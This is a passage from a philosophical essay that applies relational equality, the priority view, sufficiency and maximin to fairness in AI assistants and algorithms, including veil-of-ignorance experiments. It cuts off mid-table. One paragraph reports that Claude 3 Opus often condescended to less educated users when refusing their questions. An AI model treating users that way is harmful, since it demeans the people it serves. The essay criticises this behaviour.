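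Giving everyone the better assistant would also result in 50 jobs for each group, and the better-served group would lose the same 20 jobs. In a competition, even levelling up the service leaves some people with worse results. It is still the better policy where possible, because people use good assistants for much more than competing for jobs. Withdrawing help makes sense only if the provider cannot extend it to everyone in time, or at all.

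Freiman doubts that many goods are positional. Education helps people compete for jobs, but a better-educated workforce can also create jobs. If holding back the well-educated opened five jobs to the less educated but prevented the creation of six, it would harm the people it was meant to help. The same could happen with the two assistants. If weaker applications made matching people to jobs so hard that employers filled only 56 of the 100 jobs, each group would get 28, and the worse-served group would lose two. That group would gain only if employers filled more than 60.

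Freiman makes a similar point about self-respect, which matters for O'Neill's argument. People compare themselves on many scales, and a philosopher does not feel inferior to a doctor for publishing less in medical journals. As a society grows richer, it can support more clubs, sports and professions for people to excel in, so the poor can gain self-respect without catching up in wealth. This is a good reason not to assume that every gap humiliates someone. The argument is weaker for stigma attached to race or caste, which tends to follow people from one setting to another.

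### Relational accounts of fair algorithms

Zhang applies Anderson's theory to software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime before trial. Judges in many parts of the United States use such predictions when deciding whom to detain. One well-known system, COMPAS, is about 60% accurate for both Black and white defendants, but it labels harmless Black defendants as dangerous almost twice as often as harmless white ones.

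Zhang argues that equalising that error rate would not be enough. Suppose the software wrongly flagged 20% of harmless defendants in each group. Many Black neighbourhoods already have very high rates of imprisonment, and each further detention there does more damage to families and community networks than it would elsewhere. The same error rate can therefore do more harm to Black communities. Zhang concludes that, where courts use such software at all, it should apply a more lenient threshold to Black defendants, and that equal accuracy is neither sufficient nor necessary for fairness.

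The argument is persuasive about why equal error rates can fall short, but it gives weaker support for setting thresholds by race. The extra damage comes from living in a neighbourhood where many people are already in prison. A threshold based on race would also favour a Black defendant from a neighbourhood with little imprisonment, and would do nothing for a white defendant from one with a lot. In addition, a more lenient threshold releases more people who go on to offend, and their victims may live in the same neighbourhoods. Whether those communities gain overall has to be measured and cannot be worked out from the ideal of equal standing.

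Zhang's other example is an algorithm that Los Angeles County uses to decide which homeless people get housing. A lottery would give everyone the same chance, but it would still leave some people on the street. Since people need shelter to live as equals, relational equality requires more housing, which no change to the algorithm can provide.

*What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) discusses harms that involve no loss of money or opportunity. Kong's team asked language models from large South Korean companies for stories about an unsolved murder involving a Pakistani and a Canadian, and the models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. In another study that Kong cites, people who searched for "lesbian wedding" mostly saw heterosexual weddings. Kong calls these representational harms, in which a system reinforces a group's subordination through stereotypes,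 demeaning portrayals, omission or rigid categories.

Kong argues that theories of fair distribution cannot explain what is wrong with such cases, and turns to Anderson's account of three kinds of hierarchy. In a hierarchy of esteem, stereotypes present some groups as deserving contempt. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give some people's interests less weight. In a hierarchy of domination, some people have arbitrary power over others. The murder stories reinforce a hierarchy of esteem, and would do so even if every Pakistani user got excellent answers.

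Kong wants to combine relational equality with distributive equality, since unequal access to jobs and credit also matters. The framework still leaves out some unfairness that does not involve oppression. Kong discusses an insurance model that wrongly treats drivers of red cars as more dangerous, and regards this as mainly an economic mistake because these drivers are not an oppressed group. But a careful driver who pays more because of a car's colour has been treated unfairly, even if nobody looks down on people who drive red cars.

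### A condescending answer, a second-class service and an unnoticed gap

Suppose an assistant gives two users the same correct advice about a tenancy dispute, but talks down to one of them because her biography mentions that she left school early. If both get the same result, measures of accuracy and outcomes would show no gap. On the relational view, she can still complain because the assistant treated her as an inferior. Claude 3 Opus often talked down to less educated users in a similar way when it refused their questions.

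Anderson defines a social hierarchy as durable, systematic and based on group membership, so one rude reply does not create one. A widely used model easily can, because it may reply rudely to everyone with a similar background for as long as it is in service. Whether software can feel contempt makes little difference, because the user still learns what people like her can expect, and the developer is responsible once it knows how the model treats them.

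If a model condescends to a woman with little schooling but not to other users, condescending to everyone would remove the difference in treatment but would not help her. It might end the suggestion that people with little schooling are inferior to other users, but it would annoy everybody. The obvious remedy is to treat her as the model already treats the others, which would not make them worse off.

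A visibly second-class service is harder to judge. A cheaper subscription with slower answers need not mark anyone as inferior, any more than a cheap train ticket does. But if a welfare office sends claimants to a chatbot while business owners can ring an official, claimants could reasonably conclude that the office thinks their time matters less, even if the chatbot is just as accurate. The philosopher Marilyn Frye, whom Wolff quotes, observed that differences in power show up in who has access to whom, as when students have to fit in with their professors' office hours. Special review of moderation decisions for prominent accounts is somewhat similar.

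The office could hide the difference by never mentioning the telephone line. This might spare claimants some humiliation, but the office would still be giving their interests less weight, which is what Anderson means by a hierarchy of standing. However, if officials answer the telephone only for cases that software handles badly, and anyone with such a case can call, the office is no longer ranking the people it serves.

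The last case is a gap between strangers that neither will ever notice, like the one between the farmer in Ethiopia and the accountant in Leeds. O'Neill says that equality gives us no reason to object to the inequality in the Divided World, and much the same seems true here. Neither user dominates the other, and the farmer never makes the comparison that might humiliate him.

The farmer may still have a complaint about the provider. Anderson later wrote that "justice is fundamentally a virtue of agents, not a distributive pattern", a line quoted in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021). If the provider never tested the farmer's language because it did not think his interests worth the expense, it failed to treat him as an equal. If it did all it reasonably could, nothing is wrong on the relational view. Anyone who still thinks the gap regrettable needs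 another reason, such as the farmer's poverty, and O'Neill accepts that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off. A small gap may also become visible if it lasts, since a region that gets worse medical and business advice for years could end up poorer and more dependent on others.

### Objections from Arneson and Lippert-Rasmussen

Arneson thinks Anderson has mistaken a means for an end. If perfectly equal relationships left people with miserable lives that some inequality would improve, he would accept the inequality. He thinks whether a relationship counts as oppressive should depend on whether it harms people's well-being, by which he means achieving what is objectively worthwhile in life rather than merely feeling content.

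That definition brings Arneson closer to Anderson than he first appears. If self-respect and freedom from domination are themselves part of a worthwhile life, he can condemn a condescending assistant even when its users don't mind. The remaining dispute is whether equal relations can outweigh a greater loss of well-being. Arneson says they cannot, while Motchoulski would accept some loss for a large enough reduction in hierarchy, though partly because the people at the bottom would benefit.

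Arneson also attacks the guarantee at the centre of democratic equality. Under Anderson's theory, it does not matter who gains above the guaranteed level. Arneson thinks that if a tax change could help either people just above that level or people far above it, justice favours helping those just above. He also argues that the guarantee is too strict, because some people are so ill or badly injured that no amount of money could bring them up to the level, and others could reach it only at enormous cost to everyone else. Anderson could soften the guarantee by allowing for cost, but she would then have to say how much help is enough. On the tax change, she could answer that justice between citizens is only part of morality, and that kindness may favour the poorer group. That would be a significant concession, since most people would call it unfair, not just unkind, to favour the rich.

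Arneson's reply about responsibility is stronger. He imagines a mountain rescue team that can save only one of three parties: schoolchildren caught in an unexpected blizzard, experienced climbers who knowingly chose a dangerous route, or tourists who ignored warnings and got drunk on the way. Arneson thinks the children have the best claim, partly because the others chose their risks. Most people would probably agree. But the example shows only that choice can matter when rescuers cannot save everyone, which does not justify leaving the uninsured driver to die when an ambulance is already there.

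Another challenge is that relational equality may be a form of distributive equality. Wolff lists Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen among the philosophers who have discussed whether the two approaches could merge, perhaps by treating respect or status as the good to distribute. If they could, Anderson would have added an item to the list of things people should have equally rather than found a different kind of equality. The problems of distributive equality could then return, including levelling down, since one way to equalise respect is to treat everyone with contempt.

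A possible reply comes from O'Neill's society of alternating oppressors, whose two halves get equal amounts of status over a lifetime but never live as equals. Equal status among users is also compatible with domination. A provider that could close any account without giving a reason would hold the same arbitrary power over all its users, and comparing the users with one another would not reveal it.

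A distributive egalitarian can answer that status should be equal at every moment, and that the people who run the provider belong in the comparison too. Distributive and relational egalitarians would then object to much the same things, but they would still tend to favour different remedies. A provider can correct an unequal distribution of computing time by moving some from one user to another. It can correct arbitrary power over accounts only by giving up some of its own power, for example by publishing its rules, giving reasons for its decisions and letting someone independent overturn them.

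## Raising welfare instead: the total, the worst-off and a minimum for all

Someone can want an AI system to do more for its worst-served users without valuing equality, because they may care only about how well those users fare, not how far behind the others they are. Utilitarianism, the priority view, maximin and the sufficiency view all rank policies by people's absolute levels of welfare, but each ranks a different one of the five hypothetical policies highest. In the table, x is again the welfare of each member of the worse-served group, and y is the welfare of each member of the better-served group.

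| View | What it maximises | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | x + y | P1 (140) |
| Priority view, with the natural logarithm | ln x + ln y | P3 (8.333) |
| Maximin | the smaller of x and y | P4 (60) |
| Sufficiency view, with a threshold of 45 | x + y, among policies that give everyone at least 45 | P2 (136) |

None of them picks P5.

### Total welfare and who receives it

Utilitarianism favours P1 because its outcomes, 40 and 100, have the highest sum. It would favour a policy that gave the two groups 0 and 141 over P1. In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve quote John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". One person can sensibly accept a loss this year for a larger gain next year, because both fall to the same person. Utilitarianism applies this reasoning to a whole population, but under P1 the users who do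 badly never receive what the others gain.

Utilitarians can reply that they treat everyone alike, since a unit of happiness counts the same whoever has it. Parfit finds this plausible but thinks it is false. He imagines that we could help only one of two strangers, either raising Tom from 10 to 20 or raising Ted from 80 to 91. Utilitarians have to help Ted, because he would gain 11 and Tom would gain 10, but most other people would help Tom.

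Utilitarians have a better reason to help the badly off when distributing resources than when distributing welfare, because resources usually do less good the more a person already has. Suppose a provider has 100 hours of computing time to divide between two users, and each user's welfare is ten times the square root of their hours. An equal split gives each user 70.7 units of welfare, or 141 in total, while a split of 80 and 20 gives a total of only 134. A utilitarian would therefore divide the time equally, even without valuing equality for its own sake.

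This reason disappears if one user is much better at using the time. If the second user gets twice as much welfare from the same number of hours, the views disagree:

| View | Hours (first user, second user) | Welfare (first user, second user) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 20, 80 | 44.7, 178.9 |
| Priority view, with the natural logarithm | 50, 50 | 70.7, 141.4 |
| Maximin | 80, 20 | 89.4, 89.4 |

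The successful business owners in the Kenyan trial were like the second user, since they gained from the AI adviser while struggling owners did not. A utilitarian provider might well give more help to people like them. The figures for the five policies already measure welfare, so they include any diminishing returns, and utilitarians have no further reason to move away from P1.

### How much priority the worse-off get

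The priority view adds up a function of each person's welfare that rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve break the view down into three claims:

- Each extra unit of a person's welfare has less moral value than the one before.
- The value of a unit does not depend on how anyone else fares.
- We ought to maximise the sum of these values.

With the natural logarithm as the function, P3 scores 8.333, P2 scores 8.329 and P1 scores 8.294. With the square root, P1 comes first. Moving from P1 to P2, the worse-served group gains 6 and the better-served group loses 10, so P2 scores higher only if each unit gained counts for more than about 1.67 times as much as each unit lost. Over that step, a unit gained counts for about 2.2 times as much with the logarithm, but only about 1.5 times as much with the square root.

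Other curves lead to other policies:

| Function of welfare w | Choice |
|---|---|
| Square root of w | P1 |
| Fourth root of w | P2 |
| Natural logarithm of w | P3 |
| −1/w³ | P4 |

A designer who accepts the priority view but hasn't chosen a curve can therefore rule out only P5. A designer who values equality must similarly choose the weight λ, although no value of λ makes P2 the single best policy.

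The prioritarian ranking depends on people's starting welfare as well as on the curve. Prioritarians care about how well off people are overall, but the scores above count only the assistant's benefits. If everyone had another 100 units from the rest of their lives, P1 would score best under the logarithm, because 140 and 200 are much closer in proportion than 40 and 100. A prioritarian may therefore agree with a utilitarian about most small differences in service between people who are otherwise equally well off. The two views differ much more when some users are poor or ill and others are not.

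"Worse off" can also refer to a moment or to a whole life. Parfit describes two people, Ruth and Jane. Ruth is in pain and Jane is happy now, but Ruth has had the better life. Prioritarians who look at whole lives would give Jane a slightly larger benefit, while those who look at the present would relieve Ruth's pain. Some consider both. An assistant can often tell from a conversation that someone is in distress, but it rarely knows how their life has gone.

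### Why the priority view often narrows gaps

Suppose a policy takes one unit of welfare from a user at 100 and gives it to a user at 40. The total stays the same and the gap shrinks. A prioritarian approves because the unit matters more when it goes to someone at 40, and it would matter just as much if nobody were better off. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

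The priority view therefore has what Thomas Nagel called "a built-in bias towards equality", although it treats equality only as a means. The utilitarian argument from diminishing returns also treats equality as a means, but Parfit points out two differences. Diminishing returns are a generalisation about the world and sometimes fail, as with the user who was better at using computing time. The claim that benefits to the worse-off matter more is a moral one, so such exceptions cannot refute it. It also gives a benefit more weight because of who receives it, not because the benefit is larger.

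Prioritarians can also support a policy that widens a gap. They would welcome the hypothetical upgrade that improved an assistant's English more than its Amharic. Unlike telic egalitarians, they would not count the wider gap as a drawback.

### One person with two possible futures

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, raised a much-debated objection to the priority view. It concerns choices that affect only one person. In a later version, a parent has to move the family either to a city or to a suburb. The parent's only child, Cathy, has a 50% chance of developing a disability. The city has specialist care, while the suburb has better schools and more space. These are Cathy's possible levels of welfare:

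| | Cathy stays healthy | Cathy becomes disabled | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 49.5 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 50 |

The suburb is slightly better for Cathy in expectation. But on the usual version of the priority view, with either the logarithm or the square root, the parent has to choose the city, because the 9 units Cathy might gain there if disabled count for more than the 10 she might lose if healthy. Otsuka and Voorhoeve find this hard to justify, because the parent would be choosing against the expected interests of the only person affected, for the sake of a moral value that is not a value to Cathy.

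They compare this with a family of two children, Ann and Ben. Ann will certainly be healthy and Ben will certainly be disabled, with the same figures as before. Here they think the parent should choose the city. Otsuka's *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (2012) gives two reasons why the cases differ. A parent who chose the suburb could tell Cathy, however things turned out, that it had been the best bet for her, but could not say this to Ben, who never stood to gain from it. Ben's claim also competes with Ann's, whereas Cathy competes with nobody. The priority view applies the same calculation to both families.

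Parfit answers with a case between these two. One of two strangers is badly off and the other is well off, but we do not know which is which. We can give a benefit to whoever is badly off, or a slightly larger one to whoever is well off. Otsuka agrees that we should help the one who is badly off, although this lowers the expected welfare of both. But each stranger has the same prospects as Cathy, an equal chance of being badly off or well off. If one of them turns out to be badly off and complains that we should have helped, it is hard to see why the complaint is justified only when a second stranger exists.

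Parfit also thinks that people who decide for someone else should be more cautious than that person would have to be. If the person can choose and prefers the gamble, we should respect that. This argument is weaker against Otsuka and Voorhoeve's version of the case, because their figures are based on what someone concerned only with Cathy's interests would prefer on careful reflection, so they already include any dislike of risk that person has.

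Parfit then changes the priority view so that it also gives extra weight to people whose prospects are poor. Suppose doctors can ensure that Jack and Jill both live to 70, or take a gamble. In one version, the gamble affects only Jack, who lives to either 90 or 60, so his life expectancy is 75. In the other, either Jill lives to 90 and Jack to 70, or Jill lives to 70 and Jack to 60, so Jack's life expectancy is 65 and Jill's is 80. The revised view can allow the first gamble and forbid the second, because the second leaves Jack with worse prospects.

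Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept that this is the most plausible version of the priority view, but think it does not go far enough. It can still require the parent to choose the city for Cathy. It also cannot distinguish between two families in which each child has a 50% chance of becoming disabled, because each child's chances are the same in both. In the first family, exactly one child will be disabled, and in the second, either both will be or neither will. Only in the first will one child be able to complain that the parent helped a better-off sibling instead.

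Parfit's best example in favour of the priority view compares two hells. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In the other, a billion people each suffer for one minute. The second contains slightly more suffering in total, but the first seems clearly worse. The priority view can explain this, but egalitarians cannot appeal to inequality within either hell, because everyone in it suffers equally. *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed* (O'Brien 2026) discusses one of Otsuka's own cases, which also seems to favour the priority view over egalitarianism.

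Otsuka and Voorhoeve seem right about choices made for one person's sake. They cite studies in which people gave much more weight to the worst-off when choosing between people than when choosing between one person's possible futures, though they note that some read the evidence differently. An AI agent that manages one user's savings should take the risks that are best for that user's expected welfare, without giving extra moral weight to the worse outcomes. A provider that decides which users get more help is choosing between people, so the objection gives it much less reason to reject the priority view.

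### Small losses at the bottom

Maximin picks P4 because 60 is the highest level that any of the policies gives to the worse-served group. The rule looks only at the lowest level, so it would still pick P4 over a policy that gave the two groups 59 and 500. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, give an example that is less extreme but just as awkward for maximin. Two models distribute benefits among five people:

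| Model | Benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 4 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 5 |

Under D, one person has 2.5% less than under A, and the other four have more. Heidari and colleagues think D is clearly better. Under maximin, A is better, although choosing it gives up gains totalling 1.02 for four people to avoid a loss of 0.02 for one.

Rawls's difference principle is less vulnerable to this example than maximin is. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes it as maximin applied in a particular context and under particular conditions, so an objection to the general rule need not apply to Rawls. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), Rawls also gave priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group that includes more than the very worst-off. If that group is the bottom two people in the example, their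 average is 0.8 under A and 0.84 under D, so the principle favours D. It would still rule out any gain to the other three, however large, that lowered this group's average.

Maximin also permits some levelling down. When the software fault reduces the groups from 40 and 100 to 40 and 40, the lowest level stays the same, so maximin ranks the two outcomes equally. A stricter rule called leximin solves this problem by comparing the worst-off first, then the next worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. It therefore ranks 40 and 100 higher.

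### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt argued that people who object to poverty usually object to the poor having too little, not to their having less than others. Few people are troubled by the gap between the rich and the very rich, although it can be enormous. He also pointed out that equal shares can be disastrous. If ten people each need five units of medicine to survive and there are only forty units, an equal division leaves everyone with too little to survive, while giving five units each to eight people would save those eight.

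This is a strong argument against strict equality, but a utilitarian would also save eight people, and so would most pluralist egalitarians. Frankfurt's view is distinctive because he is indifferent to inequality once everyone has enough.

With a threshold of 45, P1 fails because half the users get only 40. The other four policies all give everyone enough, and P2 has the highest total among them. Choosing P2 for that reason relies on utilitarianism, because the threshold alone doesn't rank the policies that meet it.

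The winner depends on the threshold. P1 wins if the threshold is 40 or lower, P2 if it is above 40 and up to 46, P3 if above 46 and up to 52, and P4 if above 52 and up to 60. Raising the threshold from 46 to 47 therefore leaves each member of the better-served group 10 units worse off, and it is hard to believe that a one-unit change in the threshold could matter so much.

A higher threshold creates another problem, because no policy can give everyone enough. With a threshold of 75, P1, P2 and P3 each bring half the users up to it. A designer who counts the people with enough, and breaks ties by total welfare, picks P1, while one who minimises the total shortfall picks P3. Counting people also makes it more important to move one user from 74 to 75 than to move another from 10 to 70. A sufficientarian can avoid this by giving more weight to benefits for people further below the threshold,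 but that is the priority view with an upper limit.

Thresholds are less arbitrary when they come from a particular task. An answer about where to run a petrol generator is good enough only if it warns about carbon monoxide, and an answer about a benefit claim has to give the correct deadline. A developer could ensure that every user gets answers that meet such standards before spending anything on better style or speed. This sets a minimum for the quality of the service, which is easier to define than the point at which a person's whole life is good enough.

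### From a rule to a training objective

Developers usually train a model by minimising its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Heidari and colleagues kept that goal but required the model to provide a minimum level of welfare:

minimise the loss, subject to (b₁^α + b₂^α + … + bₙ^α)/n ≥ τ

Here bᵢ is the benefit to person i, n is the number of people, and τ is the minimum level, which the developer chooses. For a model that predicts salaries, they suggest defining the benefit as the predicted salary minus the correct salary, plus 1. Someone whose salary the model predicts exactly gets a benefit of 1, and someone whose salary it underestimates gets less.

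The exponent α sets how much priority the worse-off get. When α is 1, the measure is average benefit, as in utilitarianism. At 0.5 it uses the square root of each benefit, and at zero the logarithm replaces the power. Negative values, with a minus sign before each term, give even more priority to the bottom, and as α falls without limit the ranking approaches leximin. Heidari and colleagues mainly studied values between 0 and 1. In their five-person example, α has to fall to about −64 before model A beats model D, which shows how extreme maximin is compared with the usual versions of the priority view.

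In the paper's experiments, raising the minimum made the models less accurate. It also consistently narrowed the differences between social groups in rates of false positives and false negatives, and it often limited inequality between individuals. Although the constraint set no limit on gaps, it had these effects because of the built-in bias towards equality.

The main weakness is the definition of benefit. A salary model can meet the minimum by overestimating everyone's salary a little, which makes its predictions less accurate and may not make anyone richer. The formula also applies the curve only to the benefit from the model. A wealthy applicant whose prediction is too low therefore gets priority over a poor applicant whose prediction is accurate, which is the opposite of what many prioritarians would want.

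Maximin leads to a different objective. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes "minimax" algorithms, which measure fairness by the worst outcome across all groups rather than by the differences between groups. The developer looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible. For a language model, training could work as follows:

1. Sort the training text by group, for example by language or dialect.
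2. Measure how badly the model predicts each group's text.
3. Give more weight to the group with the highest loss.
4. Update the model using the new weights, then measure again.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the text, so a dialect that makes up a thousandth of the text has roughly a thousandth of the influence. The minimax objective removes this disadvantage by minimising the highest loss of any group. It also differs from an objective that penalises the gap between groups, which a model can reduce by getting worse at English. Getting worse at English doesn't reduce the highest loss if Amharic speakers have it. A model trained on the minimax objective could still get worse at English, so a developer would want to keep some weight on the average.

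The method has its own version of maximin's hard case, because some text is inherently harder to predict. If one group writes mostly poetry and another mostly fills in forms, the poets may have the highest loss throughout training, and training would keep sacrificing performance for everyone else to make tiny improvements in poetry. A developer can reduce the problem by comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable on that group's text, if it can estimate that. Even then, it would be measuring service quality rather than welfare, and the worst-served group, such as scholars who write in Latin, might be prosperous.

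### Whether maximin in one system helps the worst-off in society

Choosing the best policy for the worst-off in each system separately can leave the worst-off in society with less than they could have had. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, raised this objection to the use of Rawls in machine learning. Suppose two groups use both a tutoring system and a job-matching system, and each system has an uneven option and an even one:

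| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, uneven | 1 | 6 |
| Tutoring, even | 2 | 2 |
| Job matching, uneven | 6 | 1 |
| Job matching, even | 2 | 2 |

Under maximin, both systems pick the even option, so each group ends up with 4. If both had picked the uneven option, each group would have had 7.

Utilitarianism avoids this problem as long as the systems don't affect each other, because the highest totals in each system then add up to the highest total overall. The priority view has a milder version of the problem. With the logarithm, it picks the uneven options here, but it would switch to the even ones if they gave each group 2.5, leaving each group with a total of 5 instead of 7. Paseau and Saunders (2015) show in *Fairness and Aggregation* that the problem is general. Two distributions that are each fair on their own can be unfair together, and two unfair ones can combine into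 a fair one.

The example depends on each group doing badly in a different system. If Group 1 did worse in both systems, the uneven options would leave it with 2 and Group 2 with 12, while the even options would give each group 4. Applying maximin in each system would then help the worst-off overall. Disadvantages in education, employment and credit often fall on the same people, so this pattern may well be more common. The objection shows that applying maximin in one system does not guarantee a benefit to the worst-off in society, but not that it usually harms them.

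Rawls intended the difference principle for the basic structure, meaning a society's main institutions taken together. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) agrees that the principle is not meant to govern every decision an algorithm makes, but adds that companies can seriously affect how a society is structured, and that when they do, concern for the worst-off should guide their decisions too. Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, goes further and argues that some of the responsibilities of the basic structure now also belong to private organisations. This is plausible for a company whose systems decide who gets work or credit across a whole country, but much less plausible for a small firm that sells a recipe assistant.

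*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a reply to Franke, accepts that applying the principle locally is not enough and suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a basic income might do more. Only governments can do these things, but a developer can find out whether the users its system serves worst are also badly off in the rest of their lives. If they are, improving their service is likely to help the worst-off in society too. If they are well off, a prioritarian would rather spend the money on someone else, even if that leaves the gap between users as it is.

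## What people choose for an AI assistant when they do not know their own position

People who know how each policy would affect them have a reason to favour the one that benefits them most. Of the five hypothetical policies, P1 is best for a user in the better-served group, and P4 is best for a user in the worse-served group. The veil of ignorance, a thought experiment Rawls made famous in 1971, removes this bias by having people choose the rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Iason Gabriel proposed choosing principles for AI this way in 2020, and Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested the idea with 2,508 people in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023).

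### Why Rawls and Harsanyi expected different choices

In Rawls's version, the people choosing do not know their class, race, sex, talents or values. They know general facts about economics and psychology, and each tries to do as well as possible. Rawls argued that they would use maximin, which means judging each arrangement by its worst position.

The economist John Harsanyi had published a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and expected a different choice. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) supposes that a chooser has the same chance of taking anyone's place. A rational chooser picks the arrangement with the highest expected welfare, which also has the highest average welfare. With an even chance of landing in either group, a chooser would expect 70 units under P1 and 61 under P4, so Harsanyi's chooser picks P1, while a maximin chooser picks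 P4.

Neither would pick P5, the perfectly equal policy, because both groups do better under P4. Rawls also assumes that the choosers feel no envy and would not give anything up just to stop others having more. This assumption excludes levelling down from the start, so the thought experiment is not independent evidence against the view that equality is valuable in itself.

Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational because people who follow it act as if the worst outcome were nearly certain. Suppose you live in New York and can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but taking the Chicago job means catching a plane. If you followed maximin, you would stay in New York however unlikely a crash was, and for the same reason you would never cross a street.

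Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it made sense under three conditions:

- The choosers have little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- They can live with the worst outcome that maximin guarantees, and care relatively little about getting more.
- The other options could leave them with something they could not accept.

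Rawls thought that choosing the basic rules of a society met these conditions. The choice is permanent, and someone who gambled on a rule that maximises total welfare could lose their freedom of religion.

Most choices about an AI assistant do not meet Rawls's conditions for using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. A developer often knows roughly how many users are in each group, can reverse a policy next month, and risks giving some people mediocre answers rather than taking away their liberty. Rawls's argument is more relevant when a bad answer could cost someone their life or home, but a guaranteed minimum would also address that danger. The encyclopedia entry adds that maximin is not rational even in Rawls's thought experiment if every option already guarantees basic liberties, equal opportunities and a social minimum. *What is the general Welfare?*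 (2025) points out that Rawls applied maximin only to primary goods, not to everything people have.

In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed more about morality than about decision theory. Harsanyi's assumption that people have an equal chance of being in any position expresses an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls left probabilities out to model autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. If that is right, experiments can show what people choose when they do not know their own position, but not which theory is better.

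### Trees, bots and an assistant

Weidinger and colleagues ran five online studies with people living in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in separate fields, which ranged from sparse to dense. Players with bigger harvests earned bigger bonuses. An AI assistant would add to some players' harvests, and the participant chose whether to instruct it to collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start or to collect as many trees as possible. Under the second instruction, the assistant helped the players who already had the most, because dense fields yield more.

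Some participants chose before they learned which field they had, and others chose afterwards. The table shows how much not knowing their field raised participants' odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged.

| Study | Recruits | What was different | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played a real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
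| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | The instructions had neutral labels | No detectable effect (p = 0.21) |

If half of the informed participants chose to help the disadvantaged, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% did so behind the veil. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, both much lower than the first study's 9.3.

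The instruction to collect as many trees as possible offered participants behind the veil the higher expected bonus. Harsanyi's chooser should have picked it, since at most £1.50 was at stake, but most of these participants chose to help the disadvantaged.

In study 5, the instructions were called "Principle A" and "Principle B", and participants saw only bar charts of the results. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle described in words before they reason morally about it. The original wording may instead have steered participants. One instruction mentioned disadvantaged players, while the other mentioned only trees and did not say that the extra trees would go to the players with the best fields. Study 5 was small, so it may also have missed a modest effect, although studies 1 and 4 were about the same size and found one.

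### Whether people kept their choice, and why they made it

Rawls expected people to stand by their choice after the veil had lifted. To test this, the researchers gave each participant a new random field and asked which instruction they would choose for another round. They were most interested in people whose first choice had helped them but would not help them in the new field. In studies 1 to 3, these people were more likely to repeat their choice if they had first chosen behind the veil, with odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3. Studies 4 and 5 detected no difference.

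Of the people in study 2 who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66% of the veil group and 30% of the informed group kept that choice. Of those who had first chosen the largest total, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the informed group kept theirs.

The difference between 66% and 30% probably overstates the veil's effect. Everyone in that comparison had started with a poor field. Many in the informed group had presumably chosen to help the disadvantaged because they knew they were disadvantaged, so it is not surprising that they switched when they got a good field. The second choice was also hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by sticking to a principle. But this kind of selection should also have made the veil group more likely to stick with the largest total, and it did not. Perhaps many of the people who chose the largest total behind the veil were gambling on a good field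 rather than expressing a principle.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness explains the choices better than caution does. After the game, participants explained their choice in their own words, and raters noted who mentioned fairness or equality. In study 1, these mentions accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, by one standard measure. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political orientation for 2.5% or less.

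This comparison is biased towards fairness as the explanation. People who have just chosen to help the disadvantaged can easily call that fair, so their explanation may partly restate their choice. The risk measure came from a general questionnaire, which was not tied to the choice in this way. In study 5, people behind the veil again mentioned fairness more often than informed participants did, but they were not detectably more likely to help the disadvantaged. In study 4, the veil had an effect even though participants knew that no other person could gain or lose. Some of them may have wanted to protect themselves from a bad field, or may have applied a habit of fairness to bots.

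The studies also cannot show whether people want equal outcomes. Neither instruction equalised the harvests or took trees from anyone. A telic egalitarian would choose to help the players with the poorest fields, but a prioritarian or a follower of maximin could too. Weidinger and colleagues call the instruction "prioritarian", though they also describe it as maximising the lowest outcome, which is maximin. They suggest testing other principles, such as equal benefits for everyone, or a guaranteed minimum combined with a high total.

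### When a guaranteed minimum is an option

Older experiments on income had already included that combination. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) put university students in Canada, the United States and Poland into groups of five and asked each group to agree on a principle for distributing income. In most experiments, chance then decided each student's income class, and in the practice rounds students received one dollar for every $10,000 of income. A group that failed to agree got a distribution picked at random.

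The booklet for students contained a practice problem with four ways of distributing yearly household income across five classes. If the classes are equal in size, the distributions compare as follows, in dollars:

| Distribution | Average income | Lowest income | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
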